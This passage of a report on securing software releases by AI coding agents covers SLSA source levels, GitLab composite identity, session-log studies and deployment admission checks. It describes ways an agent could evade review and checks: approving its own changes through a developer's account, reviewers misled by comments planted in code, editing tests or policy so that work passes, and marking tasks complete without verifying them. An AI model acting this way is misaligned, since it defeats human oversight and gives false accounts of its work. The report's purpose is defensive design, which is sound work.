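Even with a complete candidate, D1 can behave differently from one day to the next because it depends on things outside the image.

- **Secrets** are the passwords and keys that D1 uses. If someone replaces the key for the payment service, customers' payments could go to a different account.
- **Feature flags** are switches that turn parts of a program on or off while it runs. Someone could use one to disable the new rounding without deploying anything.
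- **Remote configuration** is any other setting that D1 reads from elsewhere, such as the address of a service that supplies tax rates.
- **Database contents** include the customers' details and perhaps the tax rates themselves. A wrong rate gives a wrong invoice even if the calculation is correct.
- **Code fetched at run time** might be a plug-in that D1 downloads when it starts. D1's digest covers the instruction to download the plug-in but not the plug-in itself.

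The company can bring some of these under the control by packaging the plug-in inside D1, or by having D1 compare the download with an expected digest. Secrets should stay outside the image. If the company put its test passwords into the image, it would need a different image for production, whose digest would not match the one it tested. Gavrilov and Ylli add that keeping secrets out of the artefact does not hide them from the code, because a running program can read whatever its server can read.

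Changes to settings may also take effect later than people expect. In Gavrilov and Ylli's system, the servers fetch their settings only during a deployment, so an edit has no effect until the next deployment, even if someone restarts the program. Redeploying the same zip file then changes how the application behaves, but a deployment log that lists only digests would show the same digest before and after.

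### Going back to an earlier release

If D1 turns out to be faulty, promotion lets the company roll back just by selecting D0's digest, and the servers run the same bytes as before. A company that had not kept D0 would have to rebuild it from the old commit. More than a quarter of the old builds that Malka and colleagues tried no longer worked, and the rest often installed different packages.

SmolForge describes rollback as switching production to an earlier deployment, which Forge records as a new event so that the history stays complete. In Gavrilov and Ylli's system, a rollback follows the same steps as a release, so it should take about as long, between six and seven minutes. This is an estimate, because the team did not need a rollback during the study. An old image may contain vulnerabilities that the company has since fixed, so the deployment check needs rules about which old images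 can be redeployed.

Rolling back the image leaves the database unchanged. Suppose the release of D1 replaced the database column `line_tax` with `total_tax`. D0 still uses `line_tax`, so it would fail when it tried to create an invoice. The company could restore a copy of the database from before the release, but it would lose every invoice created since then. Gavrilov and Ylli take such a copy before each change to the structure of a shared database, but they have never tested restoring one.

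Their team also requires every database change to work with the previous release. They need this rule even in a successful rollout, because the old and new versions run side by side for several minutes. Under the rule, the invoice company would add `total_tax` first, have D1 fill in both columns, and remove `line_tax` only when it no longer expected to need D0. No program enforces the rule in Gavrilov and Ylli's system, so a developer or an agent could break it by accident. That would be a particular problem under Anthropic's arrangement, where the agent may roll back without asking again, because the company might not learn that D0 no longer works until the agent deploys it.

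Rolling back also does not remove the data that D1 wrote. If D1 miscalculated credit notes for two hours, those credit notes are still in the database after D0 is restored, and someone has to find and correct them.

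## Can the records show whether a person or an agent wrote and reviewed the change?

D1's provenance goes back only as far as commit C1. The build platform starts by fetching C1, so it has no evidence of who wrote the new tax calculation, who asked for it or whether anyone read it before the merge. C1 includes an author's name, but Git takes that name from a setting on the computer that makes the commit and doesn't check it. The agent can enter its own name, the developer's or that of a colleague who had no part in the change.

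The repository host has better evidence because it checks a credential before it accepts a push or an approval. SLSA version 1.2 added a Source Track, which sets out what a host should record about each change and which rules it should enforce.

### Four levels for source history

SLSA's *Source* grades branches, such as the invoice service's main branch, on four levels. Each level adds to the one below it.

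Level 1 requires a version control system such as Git and a summary attestation from the host that states the level of each commit. A commit without an attestation counts as Level 0. The attestation identifies C1 by its hash, so a verifier can match it to the commit in D1's build record.

Level 2 protects the branch's history by requiring the host to record every change, including who made it and when, and to refuse force pushes, which replace a branch's existing commits with others. If an agent merged a malicious commit, released an image built from it and then tried to erase the commit from the main branch, a Level 2 host would block the erasure. The host must also issue source provenance, a record of how each commit reached the branch, at the time of the change. SLSA leaves the format of this record to the host. Its examples include an attestation about the actors behind a commit, but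 the type is still "TBD". A host could therefore meet Level 2 without distinguishing agents from people.

At Level 3 the host continuously enforces the company's own rules on the branch. For example, the company might require every change to pass the tests before the merge. If an administrator switches this rule off to merge one urgent fix, enforcement is no longer continuous and has to start again from a later commit.

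Level 4 requires two trusted persons to agree to every change. One can upload it and the other review it, or both can review it. If the agent edits the code after they approve it, they have to review the new version. An approval for one repository or branch does not carry over to another.

In a progress report on the draft, SLSA (2025) said that two-party review was controversial because large companies often turn it on early but small projects can find it very difficult. The group put the requirement off for lack of agreement, then brought it back as the strongest control against many attacks on source code. Making it the top level lets a project with a single maintainer reach Level 3. The late addition may explain why the list of levels that a host can state in its summary attestation ends at Level 3.

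### Where automated accounts fit

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. An agent's approval therefore does not count towards Level 4.

SLSA has a separate category for automation, the trusted robot, which the organisation authorises to act in explicitly defined contexts. SLSA requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent fits this definition awkwardly because, even if the company locks down the agent's program, anyone who can file a bug report may be able to influence what the agent writes. The agent might still qualify under the literal wording, since the bug report changes its behaviour but not its own code.

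The category matters because an organisation may permanently exempt a trusted robot from two-party review. SLSA's examples are bots that move code between repositories and Dependabot, a program that proposes library updates. But the list of threats in SLSA version 1.2 describes an attacker who takes over a robot that is allowed to submit generated files without review. It recommends that two people review all changes, including those by robots, and that organisations remove all exceptions to the review rule.

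For coding agents, the threat list is the safer guide. A bot that only raises version numbers makes a narrow kind of change that a company can check with a simple program, but an agent that fixes rounding errors can edit any file in the repository.

### Five facts behind the word "author"

When GitLab (2025) introduced its identity system for agents, it noted that it had become difficult to tell who wrote some code or created a commit. The company also had to ask who had instructed the agent. At least five facts about C1 are easy to confuse: which account pushed it, who gave the task, which agent and model version did the work, in which session the agent made the edit, and who reviewed it. The host's records of these facts depend heavily on whose credentials the agent used.

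| Fact about C1 | Host's record if the agent has its own account | Host's record if the agent uses the developer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Account that pushed it | The agent's | The developer's |
| Person who gave the task | Missing, unless the host links the task to the agent's run | Seems to be the developer, even if somebody else asked |
| Agent and model version | The agent's name, probably without the model version | Missing |
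| Session that made the edit | Missing, unless the agent's logs link to the commit | Missing |
| Reviewer | The account that approved | The account that approved, which may be one the agent can use |

If an agent pushes a change with the developer's credentials, the push looks exactly like the developer's own. A signature on the commit doesn't help tell them apart if the agent can also use the developer's signing key.

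Shared credentials can also defeat the review rule. Suppose the agent has its own account but runs on a laptop where the developer is logged in. It could open the pull request from its own account and approve it from the developer's, and the host would record an approval by a human. SLSA lists this threat, in which one actor controls several accounts, and notes that robot accounts are a common way to do it. The usual remedies are to bar bots from contributing or reviewing code, or to require more human reviewers when a bot is involved.

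### Testing the two-person rule

Suppose the agent writes C1 and the developer who assigned the bug approves it. The pull request shows two names, but only one person has been involved, so the company doesn't meet Level 4. The company could instead ask a colleague to review C1 and count the developer as the uploader, which nominally gives two trusted persons. The rule depends on the uploader knowing what is in the change, but when an agent wrote it, the developer may have read only the bug report. The colleague would then be the only person who has read the code. The company could require both of them to read it, but that would add work for reviewers, whom Anthropic already describes as a bottleneck. Even then, a reviewer might approve the change without reading it, which SLSA says it does not currently address.

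If an agent reviews the developer's change, the developer supplies the text on which the agent bases its decision. A dishonest developer could hide an instruction to approve in a code comment, or edit a file in the repository that tells the agent how to review. Review then no longer meets the assumption that the author cannot control the reviewer's judgement. People can be fooled too, but a developer can test a trick on a copy of the agent until it works, which is impossible with a colleague. This weakness matters less for honest mistakes, and an agent may notice a rounding error on credit notes that a tired colleague would miss. An agent's review is therefore a useful addition to two human reviews, but a poor replacement for one of them.

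When one instance of a model writes the code and another reviews it, the company can't assume that they make independent mistakes. As an invented example, suppose the instance that writes the code overlooks a certain kind of fault 20% of the time. If the reviewer also overlooked 20% of these faults, independently of the first instance, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% would get past both. But if the reviewer overlooks 90% of the faults that the first instance overlooked, 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% get through, barely fewer than the 20% without a review. A company could estimate the real overlap by collecting faults that the model made in past work and counting how many a new instance finds.

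A reviewing agent based on a different model would probably share fewer of the authoring agent's blind spots. But it might still follow the same instructions planted in a comment, and if one developer runs both agents, that developer still controls both accounts.

### Naming the agent in the commit

A commit trailer is a line at the end of a commit message that gives extra information in a standard form. For example, Augustus ended a commit to a policy on AI-assisted contributions with one trailer naming Claude as co-author and another carrying his own sign-off. A commit's identifier is a hash that covers the message, so removing a trailer changes the identifier.

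The trailer is text that the developer or the agent chose to include, so it shows only that whoever made the commit said Claude had helped. An agent might also have written an entire commit without adding a trailer. The trailer in this example omits the model version and does not show which lines Claude wrote.

### GitLab's two identities in one token

On GitLab, the host records both the agent and the person. *Composite identity*, a page in GitLab's user documentation, describes a token that belongs to the agent's service account and also identifies the person who started the run. The agent can do only what both are allowed to do. If the person can administer the invoice repository but the service account has only the lower Developer role, the agent gets the Developer role.

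GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a guide for programmers who work on GitLab itself, explains that when the agent pushes a commit directly, Git's author field names the service account because the agent generated the change. Git's committer field, which identifies who added the commit, names the developer. The developer is also the author of the merge request. By default, GitLab does not let people approve their own merge requests, so if the service account were the merge request's author, the developer could approve the agent's work without anyone else.

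GitLab justifies this by treating a prompt to an AI system as equivalent to writing the code when applying compliance rules that separate authors from approvers. The arrangement makes the developer responsible for C1 and requires someone else to approve it, but it does not show that the developer read C1.

The approval check has some gaps. If the developer opens the merge request and a colleague then asks the agent to add a commit, the default check does not stop the colleague from approving it, because the colleague did not open it. GitLab can also exclude committers, but a project has to turn that setting on. Scheduled automations run without a human user, so the token doesn't identify a person for the check to exclude, and whoever set up the automation might be able to approve its changes.

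The records of agent activity are also incomplete. Composite identity does not apply to GitLab's Agentic Chat. GitLab's log of requests by agents leaves out Git operations such as copying a repository, and GitLab deletes agent sessions after a retention period. After that, the company might still be able to show that the agent committed C1 for the developer, but it could not look up the session.

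GitLab's merge request feed has shown the human as the author of an agent's commits, according to *Duo Agent Platform*, a problem report in GitLab's public tracker. Rules written for people can also obstruct agents. GitLab's *Add composite identity checks for commit* proposes a code change for projects that reject commits by unverified users. According to its test instructions, developers should expect the agent to have trouble pushing and to try workarounds. The change lets the agent commit under the identity of the developer it is helping, which satisfies the rule but makes the commit itself weaker evidence of who wrote the code.

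### What session logs can show

A session log can record the prompts, edits and commands that led to C1. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) describes a prototype that turns such logs into a structured record. The researchers tried it on 45 sessions from Khan's workstation, dated April to October 2026, in which Khan used GitHub Copilot's agent mode in a code editor for real work. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next, and found that the agent edited code in 893 episodes.

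They then looked for any check after the agent's last edit, such as running the changed program, compiling it or opening the page in a browser. Their program found none in 224 episodes, or 25.1%. To measure its error rate, Khan inspected 30 episodes it had labelled unverified and 30 it had labelled verified, without relying on those labels. The program was right about 25 of the unverified episodes and 29 of the verified ones. Correcting for these errors gives an estimate of 23.4% (0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033), with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%.

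In about one in four episodes, the agent returned control without checking its final edit. It also marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing files, 186 of them (57.8%) without any check in between.

These results come from one developer using one product, so other teams may see different rates. Earlier versions of the researchers' program put the share as high as 42.1% because they missed some of the agent's informal checks. The researchers also could not see any tests that Khan ran outside the agent. On the other hand, an episode counted as verified if a check ran, even if it failed. The study measures whether agents check their own work, not how well they find faults in somebody else's.

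The study also shows why it can be hard to find the session behind an edit. Khan and K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which one session read a file last changed in the other. A rule that links two sessions if one starts within ten minutes of the other's end found only six of these pairs. The median gap between the edit and the later reading was 8.8 days. A company that wants to trace C1 to a session therefore needs to record which files each session changed, preferably with a digest of the contents. The prototype used only file paths, so it might link the wrong sessions if someone overwrote a file between them.

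Its record is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash. When the researchers altered an entry in the middle, the program detected the change. But an agent that can rewrite the whole file could hide a change by recomputing the hashes from that entry onward, unless the company keeps a copy of the latest hash somewhere the agent can't write. The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Khare makes this point about every method of capture in a post about the recording tool AgentTrace. For example, a tool that logs the requests passing through it will miss an agent's direct edit to a file.

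Saving the complete transcript with each commit could also expose secrets. Khan and K S found text that looked like passwords or access tokens in 16 of the 45 sessions, often because the agent had repeated a secret in its own messages. Their prototype avoids this by leaving out the text of prompts, commands and files, but an investigator then can't read the developer's request in the record.

### TRACE and evidence from hardware

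TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a format for signed records of agent runs, backed by attestation from the processor. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, had contributed the format, which it developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. Confidential computing keeps a program in encrypted memory that the machine's operator can't read. The processor can also attest to the software it runs by hashing it as it loads and signing the hash with a key built into the chip.

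The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* identifies an agent that processes payments, along with its model and version. It contains hashes of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the policy that governed the run, and the log of the agent's three tool calls. It also contains the processor's measurement of the software.

If the chip and its maker's keys are sound, such a record can establish that particular software ran in a protected machine. The record is much harder to forge than a log file on the developer's laptop. But the company has to trust the measured software to log every tool call correctly, and it has to keep the log itself, because the record holds only a hash of the log. One tool call might also run a script that does many things. And if the model runs on its developer's servers, the company's processor can't measure the weights, so a hash of the weights would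 have to come from the model's developer.

OPAQUE's chief executive says that TRACE can "prove what [agents] actually did" (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). That seems too strong, because so much depends on what the software logs. Version 0.1 of the format is also only a preview that may change in incompatible ways, and its nearly 135,000 downloads in the first ten weeks do not measure how many companies use it. The Linux Foundation's announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as the host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine was later told that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the coalition. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a separate draft, proposes using some of the same standards to make records of agent conversations verifiable.

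TRACE's sample record has no field for the person who gave the task or for the resulting commit. Even with a perfect record of the agent's run, the invoice company would need another signed statement to connect that run to C1. The protected software could produce this statement by signing C1's identifier together with the digest of the TRACE record when it pushes the commit.

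## How does a deployment check decide what an agent may put into production?

The invoice company can now collect signed statements about the build, review and tests of the rounding fix. But as SLSA notes, provenance "doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". The deployment check inspects the statements just before an image starts in production, and refuses the image if anything required by the company's policy for that service is missing or wrong. It applies the same rules whether the request comes from the coding agent, the release manager or someone who has stolen the agent's credentials.

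### The decision step by step

Suppose that when a deployment request arrives for the invoice service, the check applies a policy with four requirements. The company's hosted platform must have built the image from the main branch of `company/invoice-service`, following `build/release.yml`. An authorised reviewer must have approved the exact commit. The test service must have reported a pass for the exact image within the last seven days. A release manager must have approved that image.

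1. It looks up the requested name, such as `invoice-service:1.8`, in the registry and gets a digest. From then on it uses only the digest.
2. It collects the attestations about that digest.
3. It verifies each signature and confirms that the policy trusts the signer for that kind of statement.
4. It compares the builder, source, build parameters, test result and release approval with the policy. It also takes the commit from the verified build record and looks for a signed approval of that commit.
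5. It checks that the evidence is recent enough and that nobody has revoked the image.
6. It admits the image if every comparison succeeds, and otherwise refuses it.

SLSA recommends checking the builder against a table that lists the highest Build Level the company trusts for each pair of signing key and builder name. A platform may claim Level 3, but the company may trust it only to Level 2 after examining how it works. A builder missing from the table counts as Level 1, so a policy that requires Level 3 rejects it without a special rule.

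The whole decision is one logical rule, where d is the digest, s is the service and t is the time of the request. `Trusted(x, s)` means that the signature on statement x verifies with a key that the policy for s accepts for statements of that kind.

```text
Admit(d, s, t) if and only if d is not in Revoked(t)
and there are statements b, r, q and a such that:

b (build record)      Trusted(b, s)  and  subject(b) = d
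                      and builder(b) is in Builders(s)
                      and parameters(b) = Expected(s)

r (code review)       Trusted(r, s)  and  subject(r) = commit(b)
                      and reviewer(r) is in Reviewers(s)

q (test result)       Trusted(q, s)  and  subject(q) = d
                      and result(q) = pass
                      and t - time(q) <= 7 days

a (release approval)  Trusted(a, s)  and  subject(a) = d
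```

The conditions on `subject` require all the evidence to concern the same change. Without them, an image could pass with a genuine build record, review and test result for different changes.

The rule requires only one passing test result, so the check would admit D1 even if it failed the tests twice and passed on the third run. In *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, Koch (2026) proposes rejecting a claim if any relevant evidence contradicts it. The check would then have to fetch the results directly from the test service, since an agent that delivered them could leave out the failures.

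### D1 and four altered requests

At 11:00 on 5 October the agent asks to deploy `invoice-service:1.8`, and the registry returns D1. The build record names D1, carries the platform's signature and lists the expected repository, branch and build file, with C1 as the source. The host's record shows that an authorised colleague approved C1. D1 passed its tests at 09:40, 80 minutes before the request, and the release manager has approved D1. Nobody has revoked it, so the check admits it.

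The agent then makes four other requests, each altered in one way.

| Altered request | What the check finds | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The platform builds the image from the branch `fix-rounding` | A genuine record with the wrong branch | `parameters(b) = Expected(s)` |
| The agent builds C1 on its own machine | A record signed with a key the policy does not list | `Trusted(b, s)` |
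| The agent edits the code again, and the manager approves the new image, D2, thinking the tests covered it | A test result for D1 | `subject(q) = d` |
| After the manager approves D1, someone adds a file to the image and moves tag 1.8 to the altered copy, D3 | No statements about D3 | `subject(b) = d`, among others |

SLSA also lets a verifier apply a looser branch rule and accept any commit that is reachable from the main branch, meaning that it is part of that branch's history. Under that rule, the check would accept the image only after someone merged the commit into the main branch.

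The image from the agent's own machine may be perfectly good, but the agent has to ask the platform to build C1 instead.

Refusing D3 helps only if the check sends the servers the digest it examined, because a server that looked up tag 1.8 again might get D3.

SLSA's comparison is designed to stop an attacker who can start builds and publish images but cannot write to the source repository. Coding agents write to the repository as part of their job, so the review requirement matters more for them than it does in SLSA's model. If the policy lacked that requirement, an agent that could merge its own changes could get malicious code admitted with a genuine build record.

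### How Google checks its own services

Google has described such a check, Binary Authorization for Borg, in an account last updated in May 2024. Borg runs programs, called jobs, on Google's servers. Google later contributed the check's main ideas to SLSA. It built the check to reduce insider risk, which includes an employee acting alone and an outsider with an employee's stolen credentials. A coding agent that uses an employee's credentials poses much the same problem, and the check applies to it too because it limits what one account can do, whether the account's holder is malicious or mistaken.

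Every job runs under a service identity, which determines what data the job may read. The service's owners write a policy for that identity, and changing the policy is a code change that needs review. By default a policy has three requirements:

- Google must be able to trace the image to readable source code through a signed build record. It keeps that source for at least 18 months, even if nobody merged it.
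- The source must come from a specified place in Google's repository, where most changes need approval from at least one engineer other than the author.
- The settings supplied at deployment must go through the same review as code.

The requirement for settings covers start-up options, which D1's digest does not include. If D1 had an option that turned off the new rounding, Google's default policy would require the agent to get that option reviewed before starting D1 with it. The rule would not cover a setting that D1 fetches from elsewhere after it starts.

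When Borg receives a request to start a job, its central controller, Borg Prime, uses the check to determine whether the job meets the policy for its service identity. If it does, Borg Prime issues a certificate and starts the job. Otherwise it does neither, even if the person or program making the request normally has permission to deploy. The job needs the certificate to prove its identity to Google's other services, so if an agent started an unapproved program by some other route, the program should still be unable to read data as the invoice service.

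Google may apply a weaker policy, or none, to services without access to sensitive data, and in rare cases a service can opt out of the check at deployment. Human review before every deployment is a poor fit for some work, such as developing machine learning code through repeated small changes, so Google uses other controls there.

After a job starts, a separate process checks it against the latest version of its policy at least once a day. This finds jobs that met an older policy and jobs that someone started through the emergency bypass. The process notifies the service's owners, but Google's account does not mention stopping the job. If the invoice company did the same and revoked D1 an hour after the daily check, the owners might not find out for another 23 hours, and D1 would keep running until they acted.

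A later account in *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) says that Borg launches more than 4 billion containers a week. It describes the same basic requirements of reviewed code and configuration, verifiable builds and authorisation. It also recommends requiring several independent attestations, so that if an attacker takes over the vulnerability scanner, for example, an image still needs separate statements from the build system and the testers.

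Lees and Chuvakin also write that Google introduced the policies with a dry run, which logged violations without blocking them, but the operations team ended up spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. New projects now typically start enforcing the policies after a short trial. The article moves between Google's internal system and a product of the same name that Google sells to cloud customers, so it is hard to tell which details of the 2024 account still apply. Neither account mentions coding agents or gives the number of deployments the check refuses.

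### Admission controllers in Kubernetes

Many other companies run their containers with Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts and manages containers on a group of servers called a cluster. Its nearest equivalent to Google's check is an admission controller, a program that examines a request to create or change something in the cluster before Kubernetes carries it out. Koch notes that such a controller can issue a warning, log a violation, or allow, deny or alter the request. It could therefore replace tag 1.8 with the digest it has just checked.

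A controller's policy determines what it checks. *Build System Provenance Verification*, documentation from the software vendor Alauda, shows how to make a controller called Kyverno check the builder's name in an image's signed build record. For the invoice service, this check would block the image from the agent's own machine but admit the one built from `fix-rounding`, because the right platform built it.

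Kubernetes also doesn't automatically link a service's credentials to the deployment check the way Google does. If the invoice database accepts a stored password, a program that has the password can connect from outside the cluster, where no admission controller has examined it.

Koch points out that a controller normally does not determine what a task required, whether the reviewer was independent or exactly what a manager approved. The company could program its controller to collect the records needed to check these things for every container it starts. Alternatively, a separate program could run the full check once and give the controller a signed answer.

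### Signed summaries of a check

SLSA defines a format for such an answer, called a verification summary attestation. The program that examined D1 signs a statement with D1 as its subject. The statement identifies the program, the policy it applied and where servers should fetch the image. It also gives the result, PASSED or FAILED, and the SLSA levels D1 reached. It may list the digests of the attestations the program examined.

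The controller then verifies seven things: the signature, D1's digest, the statement type, the signer's authority to sign for the named program, the location, the result and the level. Checking the location prevents one program from being substituted for another. Suppose the company has an internal debugging tool that passed its own, weaker policy. Someone could store the tool and its valid summary under the invoice service's name. The digest would match and the result would be PASSED, but the location check would fail because the summary would give the debugging tool's location.

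A summary lets a supplier prove that its software passed without revealing how it builds the software. But the company then has to trust whoever runs the program that signs the summaries, because an attacker who controlled that program could approve any image.

Summaries can also be easy to misread. The example in Oracle's *How to use Verification Summary Attestations* has the result PASSED and an empty list of levels. PASSED means that the software met Oracle's own policy, whatever that policy required, so a controller that looks only for PASSED would accept the summary even though one that requires Build Level 3 would reject it. SLSA made the time of verification optional in version 1.1 of the format, which also has no expiry field. A company that wants recent summaries has to set its own age limit and reject summaries without a time.

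### What the agent must not control

The rule takes the policy, the trusted keys and the signed statements as given. An agent that can change any of these can get a bad image admitted even when the check works as designed.

If the agent can edit the policy, it can add `fix-rounding` to the list of accepted branches and repeat the request that failed. SLSA lists this threat and recommends requiring authorisation for policy changes, such as review by two people. The invoice company should probably also keep the policy outside the invoice repository. Otherwise the agent could include a policy change in the same pull request as the rounding fix, where a reviewer concentrating on tax calculations might miss it.

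If the agent can add a trusted key, it can sign its own build records, and the image from its own machine will pass. An agent that administers the test service can issue a pass for any image. Permission to edit the tests may be enough. If C1 deletes the only test for credit notes, the test service will still correctly report that D1 passed all its tests. The company should keep the tests that the policy relies on where the agent cannot edit them, or ask reviewers to look at changes to tests separately.

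The agent must not be able to choose which policy applies either. If it could request the policy for internal tools, it could deploy D1 without a review. Google avoids this by attaching the policy to the service identity, so the invoice service's policy applies to every request to run as that service.

Lees and Chuvakin recommend that Google Cloud customers keep the policy, the list of trusted signers, and the attestations in three separate projects, each with its own access permissions. An agent that gained write access to the attestations could then add or delete them, but it could not add a signer to the trusted list.

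The company also has to decide where the policy's expected values come from. SLSA describes three options. With trust on first use, the verifier accepts the first version of a program and reports any later differences in how it was built. This is risky if an agent creates the program, because the agent's first build sets the standard for all later ones. The second option is to define the values in the source repository, but agents often have write access there. The third is for the program's owners to set the values through a protected channel. This seems safest for code written by agents, especially if changing the values requires two people.

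### Old releases with genuine records

Suppose version 1.5 of the invoice service had a flaw that let customers open each other's invoices, and the company fixed it in version 1.7. The build record for version 1.5 is still accurate, the signatures still verify, and a reviewer did approve the code. An attacker could submit version 1.5 to the check again, or an agent might do so by accident while looking for a working version to roll back to. Reusing old but genuine evidence is a form of replay.

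Verification tools have had this problem too. A flaw in slsa-verifier, a program that checks SLSA provenance, could have let an attacker make package managers install authentic older versions with known vulnerabilities. The maintainers fixed it in version 2.4.1. Fluid Attacks, a security company, publishes a copy of the advisory, which rates the severity as low, partly because the tool's support for the affected packages was experimental.

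One defence is to let evidence expire. The seven-day limit in the invoice policy would block version 1.5, whose test result dates from June. The agent could run the tests again, though, and version 1.5 would pass unless someone had since added a test for the flaw. Expiry is more useful for a vulnerability scan, because the scanner's list of known flaws grows over time. If a scan is valid for 24 hours, a flaw published one hour after the scan could go unnoticed for 23 hours. But the scanner would probably never find the flaw in version 1.5, because public lists rarely cover mistakes in a company's private code.

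Revocation blocks specific images. The company adds the digest of version 1.5 to a list, and the check refuses that image as soon as it receives the new list. But somebody has to identify every affected image. If versions 1.2 to 1.6 all had the flaw and the company built each several times, the list might need dozens of digests.

A minimum version, such as "1.7 or later", covers all of these images with one rule. The version number has to come from a signed statement, not a tag, but D1's build record does not contain a version number. The company could add a signed one, or it could require the image's commit history to include the commit that fixed the flaw. The commit rule also works if the company later backports the fix to an older version and releases it as 1.5.1, which a minimum of 1.7 would wrongly block. But it would wrongly allow an image if somebody had reverted the fix, because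 the original commit would remain in the history.

These rules also determine which images the company can roll back to. If D0 is version 1.7, the company can still return to it from D1. But if D0's last test result is eight days old, the check will refuse it until someone reruns the tests, which could delay recovery from a fault. The company could set a longer limit for images that have already run in production, as long as it keeps the list of revoked images up to date.

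### Tying the evidence to one request

A deployment check can readmit a faulty release while the evidence for it is still recent. Suppose the company deploys D1 on Monday, discovers the fault in credit notes on Tuesday and rolls back to D0. On Wednesday the agent finds that the release ticket is still open and requests D1 again. The check will admit D1 unless someone has revoked it, because the tests are only two days old and the manager's approval names D1.

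Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes to prevent this by tying all the evidence to one declared intent. The agent declares an intended action, such as deploying to production, to a central hub. The hub returns a random identifier for the request and a list of the required evidence. The agent takes the identifier to the test service, the code review system and the security scanner, and each signs a statement that includes the identifier and an expiry time. The agent carries these statements back to the hub but can't forge or alter them because it lacks the signing keys.

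The hub verifies the signatures, identifier and expiry times, and confirms that no statement is missing. It then applies a fixed policy to the facts in the statements. The policy in Salfeld-Nebgen's deployment example requires passing tests that cover at least 80% of the code, approval from two people, no open review comments, and a scan that found no critical or high-severity flaws. If the request passes, the hub deploys the software itself or gives the agent a permission limited to that action.

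On Wednesday the agent would get a new identifier, so the hub would reject Monday's statements. This would help only if the manager's approval also included the identifier and the manager thought again before approving the new request.

In the example, the test service's statement contains the identifier, the result and the percentage of code covered, but no digest or commit. The hub could verify that the tests passed for this request, but not which image they tested. The invoice company would have to add D1's digest to every statement about the image and configure the hub to compare the digests. Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges that the hub cannot verify whether the agent's declared intent matches what its user wanted.

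Facts can change between the decision and the deployment as well. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, divide the work between one component that decides and another, called the broker, that acts. The agent's proposal becomes a contract, which for a bug fix includes the changes to the code, the target service and a plan for rolling back. The deciding component admits the contract if four conditions hold:

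```text
Admit(C) = policy permits C
           and the evidence for C is fresh and from a trusted source
           and C has passed the reviews its risk level requires
           and the broker's authority for C is valid
```

The deployment check then issues a signed admission certificate. The certificate contains the contract, a hash of the evidence, the version of the policy, a validity period and a revocation number that the company can raise at any time. Only the broker can change production, and it rejects the certificate if the period has ended, the policy has changed, the revocation number is out of date or the live system has changed too much since the decision. For instance, if the company discovered after the decision that a signing key had been stolen, it could raise the number from 41 to 42, and every unused certificate with number 41 would stop working.

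He and Yu also make the amount of review depend on the risk. A trial release to a few users might need only a vote by automated reviewers, while a database change would also need human approval. This saves people's time, but security then also depends on the program that estimates the risk. If that program classifies a database change as a minor edit, no person will review it.

Koch's design, the Assurance Spine, gives each source of evidence a profile of the properties it can establish. A test program can establish that D1 passed the tests but not that a person approved the release, even if its signed report includes both claims. For each claim, trusted sources must together establish every property the policy requires. The system freezes the policy when verification begins, so a team or an agent cannot relax the rules after a test fails. Immediately before deployment, it rechecks the digest,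 policy and permissions and uses up any single-use approval, so the agent could not use that approval to deploy D1 again on Wednesday.

### Prototypes and measurements

The three proposals have reached different stages.

| Proposal | Main addition to the check | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Salfeld-Nebgen | Evidence tied to one declared intent | Proof-of-concept code, without measurements |
| He and Yu | A short-lived certificate that the broker checks again | A prototype measured on one workstation with simulated targets |
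| Koch | Limits on what each source can establish | Data formats, decision functions and tests of both, but no trials with live agents |

He and Yu tested their prototype on 500 contracts, 150 of which concerned building and releasing software. Three engineers had labelled each contract with the correct decision. The researchers ran the set five times, for 2,500 attempts. The broker's verification took a median of 0.15 milliseconds. A decision based only on the written policy took 1.84 milliseconds, and one that also used three automated reviewers took 185 milliseconds. When the company raised the revocation number, 95% of updates reached the brokers within 12.4 milliseconds. Brokers spread across several data centres would probably wait longer, but the delay should hardly matter in a rollout that takes minutes.

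The prototype chose the same level of review as the engineers in 96.8% of cases, and 0.4% of admissions violated the safety policy or what people had intended. If the 0.4% refers to all 2,500 attempts, there were ten unsafe admissions, which could come from just two contracts because each contract ran five times. He and Yu name several simpler controls as baselines but do not report an unsafe admission rate for any of them, so the figures don't show how much the certificates help. An agent that can keep submitting proposals might get unsafe contracts admitted more than 0.4% of the time, because it could change a rejected contract slightly and try again until the risk estimate came out low.

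## Who should be able to release a candidate that an agent has made?

The deployment check can refuse D1, but it doesn't start the release. Some person or program needs permission to change the production servers, and the company has to decide whether to give that permission to the coding agent.

Separation of duties is the rule that nobody should be able to both carry out and approve a sensitive action. In accounting, the clerk who enters a payment cannot also approve it. OWASP SAMM, a guide for assessing a company's software security, applies the rule to programmers by advising against giving them production credentials. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents. In its system, an agent may edit a build file, but only a human can approve it. The approval covers a hash of the bytes the human read, so any later edit cancels it.

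### Limiting the agent by its credentials

For the invoice service, the company might divide the powers like this:

| Power | Coding agent | Build platform | Release controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write code on its own branches | Yes | No | No |
| Start builds and tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sign build records | No | Yes | No |
| Change what runs in production | No | No | Yes |

The release controller is the only component that can change production. The agent's limits come from its credentials, so they hold even if it ignores its instructions. If an attacker plants an instruction to deploy immediately in a bug report, the agent may try, but the production servers will reject the attempt. Eisenach and colleagues note that text can change a model's requests but not its permissions.

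Two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can read secrets, which it needs for configuration, and open pull requests in outside repositories, which it needs for contributing code. The agent could read a password and then publish it in a pull request. The paper also recommends that when a coding agent hands a subtask such as writing tests to another agent, the second agent should not inherit permission to deploy.

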